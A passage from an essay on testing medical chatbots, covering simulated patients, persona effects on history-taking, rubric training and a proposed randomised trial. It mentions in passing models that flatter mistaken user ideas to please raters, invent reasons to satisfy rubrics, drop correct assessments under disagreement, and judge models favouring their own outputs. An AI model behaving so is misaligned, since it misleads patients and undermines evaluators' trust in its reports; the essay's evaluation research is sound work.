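Developers can score the order of steps in a conversation if the test records it. *ELICITED* (2026) describes a triage test that records which turn brought out each fact and whether that fact should have been available at that stage. Developers could use such a record to count the important facts a chatbot obtained before giving its first assessment.

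### Patients who answer every question

Simulated patients can make a chatbot look better than it is by giving a full history even when the model asks badly. In a sample conversation from MedPI, the doctor, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, asks a woman with seizures what she experiences before, during and after one, all in the same message. She answers each part in order and even mentions a metallic taste. The doctor then asks about frequency and triggers, again in one message, and she gives monthly numbers and three triggers. Fajardo and colleagues report that some of their patients were harder to interview because they resisted intrusive questions or were confused by jargon.

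*Think Like a Doctor* (2026) points out that real patients often describe their symptoms much more vaguely. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving the same medical cases to different simulated patients. One patient was informed and forthcoming, while another was private, short of time and new to the subject. All 20 models, most of them current, covered more of the necessary questions with the forthcoming patient, by an average of 7 points out of 100. They also obtained far more of that patient's facts.

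In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 covered 55% of the history with the private patient, who withheld blood test and scan results, and 90% with the forthcoming patient, who volunteered them. A developer who tested only with the forthcoming patient would credit the model for drawing out information that the patient had volunteered.

Deng and colleagues also found that doing what users ask and finding out what they have left unsaid are separate skills. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 for meeting the needs that patients expressed, but only 41 for covering the history. MiniMax M3 had the best history score, 62.3, but scored much lower than GPT-6 Sol for meeting needs, at 80.1. OpenAI's models ranked highest for meeting needs, but this result deserves some caution because an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, did most of the grading, and models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers.

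These patients' personalities came from written profiles. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, started instead with 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that separately controls the clinical facts, the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

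Matos and colleagues used five kinds of simulated patient and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how four models judged urgency. The patient's communication style could significantly change the advice. A chatbot might therefore respond correctly to a calm, articulate description of chest pain but give the wrong advice to someone who is curt or panicking. Developers can find such failures before patients encounter them by simulating the same illness with different communication styles.

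The 55% figure shows that the conversations look real to a reader, but not that a simulated patient would react to a better question as a person would, which is what a developer most needs to know. A developer could test this by trying two versions of a chatbot on both real users and the simulator, and checking whether the same version does better with both. An Oxford-led study gives reason to doubt that simulators would pass. Bean and colleagues had people use chatbots for imagined illnesses and concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated interactions fail to predict the problems that appear with human users, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

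Simulation is still an easy way to find faults. Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) tested a symptom-guidance system on synthetic cases and found that its main weakness was advice that wasn't urgent enough. They call for a test with actual users before wider clinical use. That seems the right order, because simulation can give good reason to hold a chatbot back but not enough reason to release it.

### Getting a model to follow the rule

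Once a developer has a rule and a test, the quickest way to teach the model the behaviour is to write the rule into its standing instructions. General instructions don't achieve much. MedPI instructed each model to hold a normal, patient-centred consultation in clear, everyday language, and several still delivered monologues. Specific instructions can make models overcorrect. For example, models warned about difficult patients began to correct people who had said nothing wrong.

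Training on ratings changes a model more deeply, but it teaches the model to give whatever replies raters like. Many raters would probably prefer the reply that praised the man's "really good thought" about his tablets to one that told him he was mistaken.

A developer who trains a model against a rubric can reward it for following the rule, but this training doesn't reward anything the rubric leaves out. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate. In the cough example, a model could learn to give a reason every time, even when it had to make one up.

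In CADENCE (Conversation Analytic Design for Enhanced Natural Conversation Experience), analysts study recorded calls between people to work out what each turn does, and designers base a voice agent's turns on those patterns. Hazel and colleagues apply this method to Dora, the assistant that telephones patients after cataract surgery, and study patients' replies to Dora in the same way.

For the cough rule, analysts would collect moments from telephone calls when nurses addressed a caller's theory. They would look for wordings after which callers stopped bringing the theory up, and note when in the call nurses used them. A rater who sees one reply at a time would miss the timing.

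CADENCE is slow and works best for scripted agents. A language model composes its own sentences, so a designer can no longer simply fix the wording of a turn. The evidence for CADENCE is also descriptive. Dora's updates changed several features at once, so Hazel and colleagues suggest that future studies vary them separately.

The methods work better in combination. Recordings can show what the rule should be and supply the rubric's criteria, and training against the rubric can teach the behaviour. Instructions can handle local details, such as which number to call. I'd use ratings only to choose between answers that have already passed. Developers can take some criteria from *LLM-Empowered Medical Patient Communication* (Shao, Seraj and colleagues, 2025), which lists skills from the checklists that medical schools use to assess students. The paper also found that tests of medical models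 rarely cover shared decisions, talk about uncertainty or "teach-back", in which a patient repeats the advice in their own words.

OpenAI's published aims for health are much broader than the cough rule. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a good response as one that recognises when it needs more context, explains uncertainty without overstating confidence, and helps people understand when to seek care. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and the company turns their feedback into rubrics.

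These aims fit the research on consultations well, but they don't cover whether the model should ask for context before or after it answers, or what it should do when a user disagrees. A model could meet all three aims in its first reply and then abandon a correct assessment if the user disagrees.

### Who should judge

The choice of judge can change which answer is rated higher. OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to representative health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a free model, higher than the physicians' answers on every criterion, including accuracy and communication. The panel also found that the physicians failed to ask for needed context more often than the model did.

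Physicians are the best judges of whether an answer is medically right, but they can't tell from the text whether a patient will understand it. In the Oxford-led study, people who used the models chose no better than people who didn't. A panel that read only the models' answers to the full cases would have missed this.

Patients know whether an answer makes sense to them, but they may choose a different answer than physicians would. Barone and colleagues found this difference, although they describe their expert assessment as simulated. Patients can also overlook a doctor's influence. In the British neurology recordings, they reported having a choice even when the doctor had clearly steered them towards one option.

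A conversation analyst would notice the steering. Hazel and colleagues argue for judging empathy by how patients respond during the call rather than by what they report afterwards, which avoids asking people to rate something they may not have noticed. The analyst would still need a physician to say whether any reassurance was true.

Developers should ultimately decide whether to keep a rule by its effect on health outcomes, because people consult a medical chatbot to deal with a health problem. Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a single answer, since most coughs, for example, get better regardless of the advice. In everyday testing, physicians should judge whether a reply gets the facts and the urgency right, and testers should use the patient's next turn to judge whether the reply achieved its purpose. Satisfaction matters mainly because people who dislike a chatbot stop using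 it.

### A trial in a working chatbot

Bean and colleagues have shown that researchers can randomise more than a thousand members of the public in a study of medical chatbots. A company with a chatbot already in use could test the cough rule on people who are actually ill and have agreed to take part.

Both versions of the chatbot would behave identically until a user suggested a cause. The software would then randomly assign that user to the version with the rule or the version without it. If it assigned users earlier, most of them would never suggest a cause, and including them would make the rule's effect harder to detect. The trial would count everyone assigned, including those who left before the chatbot answered. Otherwise, a version that drove people away could look good because only those who stayed were counted.

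A week later, the researchers would ask each user what they had done about the problem and what had happened since. Clinicians would then judge whether the user had sought the right care at the right time. They would see the user's symptoms but not the chatbot's replies, so they couldn't tell which version the user had talked to. The researchers would also count how many users had to raise their idea again, and ask users what they thought the chatbot had concluded about it.

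If the rule raised the share of users who take the right action from 45% to 50%, the trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need to enroll twice as many if only half of them answered the follow-up questions. A company with a popular chatbot could recruit that many people much more easily than a university could.

The researchers would also have to check how often each version followed the rule. The American antibiotics trial recorded no visits, so nobody knows whether its clinicians used what they had learned. Full chatbot transcripts would make this easy to check. Both versions would need to give the same emergency advice, and independent doctors should review early results and stop the trial if the rule seemed to delay urgent care.

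The analysis should separate users with plausible ideas from those with mistaken ones. The rule might help the man on ramipril get his tablets changed, but a man on amlodipine might remember only that the chatbot discussed his tablets and stop taking them. If users with mistaken ideas fared worse under the rule, the developer should rewrite it, even if those users rated the chatbot's answers more highly.
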